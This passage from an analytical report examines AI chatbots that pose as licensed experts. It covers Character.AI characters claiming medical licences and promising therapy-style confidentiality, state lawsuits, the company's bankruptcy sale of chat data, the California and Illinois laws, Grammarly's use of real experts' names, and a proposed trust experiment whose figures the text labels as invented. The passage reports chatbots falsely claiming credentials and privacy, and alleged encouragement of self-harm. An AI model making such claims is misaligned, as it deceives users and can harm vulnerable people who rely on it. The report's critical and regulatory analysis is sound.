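Emilie had about 45,500 interactions with users by April 17, 2026, but this figure doesn't show how many people the character misled. One person can have many interactions, and most users may never have asked about a licence. The investigator was looking for a false claim and asked questions likely to produce one. His conversation is good evidence that the character could make such a claim, but not of how often users encounter one on a platform with more than 18 million characters.

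Pennsylvania didn't have to show that the character had harmed anyone, because its Medical Practice Act lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof of injury to a particular person. That makes sense for a law meant to prevent harm, but even a win for the state wouldn't establish how common the harm is. Researchers could estimate this from a random sample of conversations with medical characters, if they also found out what the users believed and did afterwards.

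### Promises of confidentiality

A professional label can mislead people about privacy as well as competence. Two consumer organisations, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes the chatbot as saying, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones also cites the company's disclosure that it trains its models on people's conversations.

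The promise mattered more once the company went bankrupt in October 2026 and put its assets, including chat histories, up for sale. A user who believed the promise might have typed things they would never have put on an ordinary website. The test shows that a therapist character can make this promise, but it didn't measure how many people relied on it.

### State actions and the bankruptcy

Kentucky sued Character.AI's parent company and its founders in January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state alleges that characters labelled themselves psychologists, therapists and doctors and gave minors mental health advice. It is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. The materials Bot Mutiny had reviewed by December contained no court ruling on these allegations.

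Expert labels are only part of that case, which also concerns sexual content, self-harm and the collection of children's data. After the court released an unredacted version of the complaint, Oberoi (2026) reported in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that the company had added safety measures. Oberoi could not reproduce the alleged encouragement of self-harm, which is slight evidence of improvement, but one reporter's test can easily miss behaviour that depends on the character or on a long conversation.

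Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for user protections in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says that an investigation by several states had found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy rules. The company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, but the states worried that a buyer could lift the restrictions.

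By early December, the company had chosen a buyer for the app and the ongoing business. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal covers the platform, the models and the chat data, with about 21 million American accounts, more than 2 million of which belong to minors. Forty-two attorneys general objected, arguing that the buyer should keep the original privacy commitments. The sale still needed a judge's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for December 7 and 8.

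The bankruptcy is weak evidence about the legal risk of expert labels. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes several lawsuits by families whose teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves. The best known, which Megan Garcia brought over her son's death, concerned an emotionally manipulative relationship with a chatbot. Jones reports that the parties settled in October and the court dismissed the case, so there was no verdict on what caused his death.

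### What California and Illinois prohibit

Pennsylvania relied on an existing law about practising medicine. California has a newer law specifically about AI. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law* (2025). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) contains two main rules.

The first rule extends older bans on using certain titles, letters or phrases to falsely imply that one has a healthcare licence. Licensing boards can now enforce these bans against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its "advertising or functionality". The second rule prohibits terms implying that a licensed human is providing the AI's advice, care, reports or assessments. Each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation, and the boards can seek a court order to stop it.

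The word "functionality" extends the law beyond advertisements to what the product does. A company could keep the word "doctor" out of its marketing and still break the law if its chatbot told a patient it was a doctor. A hidden role is a harder case, because patients never see "You are an experienced cardiologist" and the instruction itself implies nothing to them, but the model may repeat the claim in its answers. A developer who wants the role's effect on answers could reduce this risk by also telling the model to identify itself as an AI without a licence, and then testing whether it does so when users ask.

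Characters written by users raise the question of who is responsible. The California law applies to those who develop or deploy the system, which plausibly includes a platform that runs characters its users wrote. Pennsylvania similarly argues in its petition that the company practises medicine by "allowing" a character to present itself as a licensed doctor.

The new chapter contains no explicit exception for fiction or for products with a disclaimer. A court might still consider a disclaimer when deciding what a phrase implied. A clearly labelled doctor in a detective game differs from a character that offers to assess a user's depression, even if both use the same title.

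California's law restricts what an AI system implies about credentials but not the health advice it gives, while Illinois also restricts the use of AI in therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* is meant to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy, and its purpose section lists "unregulated artificial intelligence systems" among the providers it protects people from. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025), the act bans the use of AI for therapeutic decisions but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative and supplementary support.

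A version of Emilie that never claimed to be human or licensed, but still diagnosed depression and planned treatment, would probably not be covered by California's new rules, because it would imply no credential. The Illinois act would probably cover it even if it were honestly labeled as an AI, because it would be making therapeutic decisions.

Self-help tools face fewer restrictions, though the law firm HeplerBroom advises checking that their providers don't claim to offer mental health services or therapy. The firm also says the act applies to out-of-state providers that serve Illinois residents. A summary by Bill Sponsor (2025) gives August 1, 2025 as the effective date and $10,000 as the maximum penalty per violation. The state sets the amount after a hearing, based on the degree of harm and the circumstances.

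California's law applies to healthcare professions and Illinois's to therapy, so neither would cover a chatbot that posed as a bridge engineer, though other laws might.

### Real experts in Grammarly's Expert Review

Grammarly, a writing tool, added a feature called Expert Review in August 2025. It gave paying customers comments on their drafts under the names of real writers and scholars, including the novelist Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. The journalist Julia Angwin learned from another journalist's article that her name was also used, and she sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, on March 11, 2026.

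*Class Action Complaint* (Angwin, 2026) describes what a customer saw. The tool first displayed a message that it was finding experts to review the text, then one that it was "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short description of her career. Brief comments such as "Sharpen the opening" appeared under her name next to passages of the draft. Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion, described as "inspired" by her, and a button inserted an example into the draft.

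A careful reader might have understood that Angwin had not read the draft, but other parts of the design gave the opposite impression. The tool also used the name of Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, who objected to the small check marks next to the names. He told Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, that they made the feature look official, according to Futurism's *Called Out*.

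Superhuman disabled the feature the day Angwin sued. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026) quotes Mehrotra's explanation that the tool used publicly available information to offer suggestions "inspired by the published work of influential voices". He accepted as valid the criticism from experts who felt the tool had misrepresented them. But he said the legal claims were "without merit", in a statement Angwin quotes in an article reproduced in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*. He later defended the idea behind the tool in an interview with Patel, according to PR Daily's *The Scoop*.

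Angwin's legal argument depends mainly on consent. New York law prohibits using a living person's name for advertising or trade without written consent, and California has a similar rule for advertising and selling products. For the claim under California's common law, Angwin lists four elements:

1. The company used her identity.
2. It did so to its own advantage.
3. She did not consent.
4. She suffered an injury.

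Even a tool that predicted Angwin's comments perfectly could have infringed her rights, because the injuries she alleges include losing control of her name and receiving no payment for its use. She proposes to represent everyone in the United States whose name the feature used without consent, a group of at least several hundred people.

Angwin also questions the tool's accuracy. She argues that it inferred advice from her work that she had never given and might reject, and that a customer who got a bad grade after following it could blame her. Her worry has some basis, since personas without sources sometimes led an agent to misstate named experts' positions in Kassis's tests. But the complaint doesn't measure how often Expert Review got her views wrong, and generic advice such as "Sharpen the opening" would be hard to score as right or wrong.

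John Kaag, a philosophy professor, told Times Higher Education about a different approach. He recorded 30 hours of commentary on Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* for a company called Rebind, whose chatbot inserts it verbatim into conversations with readers, with attribution and under a contract. The expert agrees to this use, and quoting what he actually said reduces the risk of inventing opinions for him. However, this approach takes much more work than putting a name in a prompt, and the expert can only comment on what he has already discussed, so a tool for reviewing new drafts could not work entirely this way.

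### Measuring trust in a label

Kaag also believes that Grammarly used experts' names to make its feedback "feel more credible". This is plausible and would explain why a company would show the names. But complaints and interviews can't establish how much a name or title raises trust, or how much of that effect a disclaimer removes. An experiment could measure both by showing people identical advice and changing only the label.

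Keeping the advice identical matters because roles also tend to make answers longer and more specialised, which might impress users even without a label. The advice should be correct in some cases and wrong in others. These invented figures show the share of people who follow the advice when half of it is wrong.

| What people see | Follow correct advice | Follow wrong advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
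| No label | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| "Doctor of psychiatry" | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |
| The same label with a disclaimer | 65% | 55% | 60% |

The share of the label's effect that the disclaimer removes is

offset = (label − label with disclaimer) / (label − no label)

On average, the disclaimer removes 7.5 of the 17.5 points that the label adds, or 43%. But it removes only a quarter of the increase for wrong advice, compared with two thirds for correct advice. This leaves people worse at telling the two apart, since the gap between the columns shrinks from 20 points without a label to 10 with the label and disclaimer. Measuring only how much people trusted the chatbot would not reveal this.

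A fourth group should see the disclaimer without the label, to check whether the warning makes people doubt any advice. The timing is also worth testing, because people may have stopped noticing a line at the top of the page by the time they ask about medication, and a reminder at that point might work better.

A disclaimer can also tell people how to reach a human. According to the summary of California's new law, an existing rule requires many healthcare providers that use generative AI for messages about a patient's clinical information to disclose this and explain how the patient can reach a human. An experiment could compare a plain warning with one that adds these contact instructions, and count how many people who received wrong advice contact someone who can correct it.
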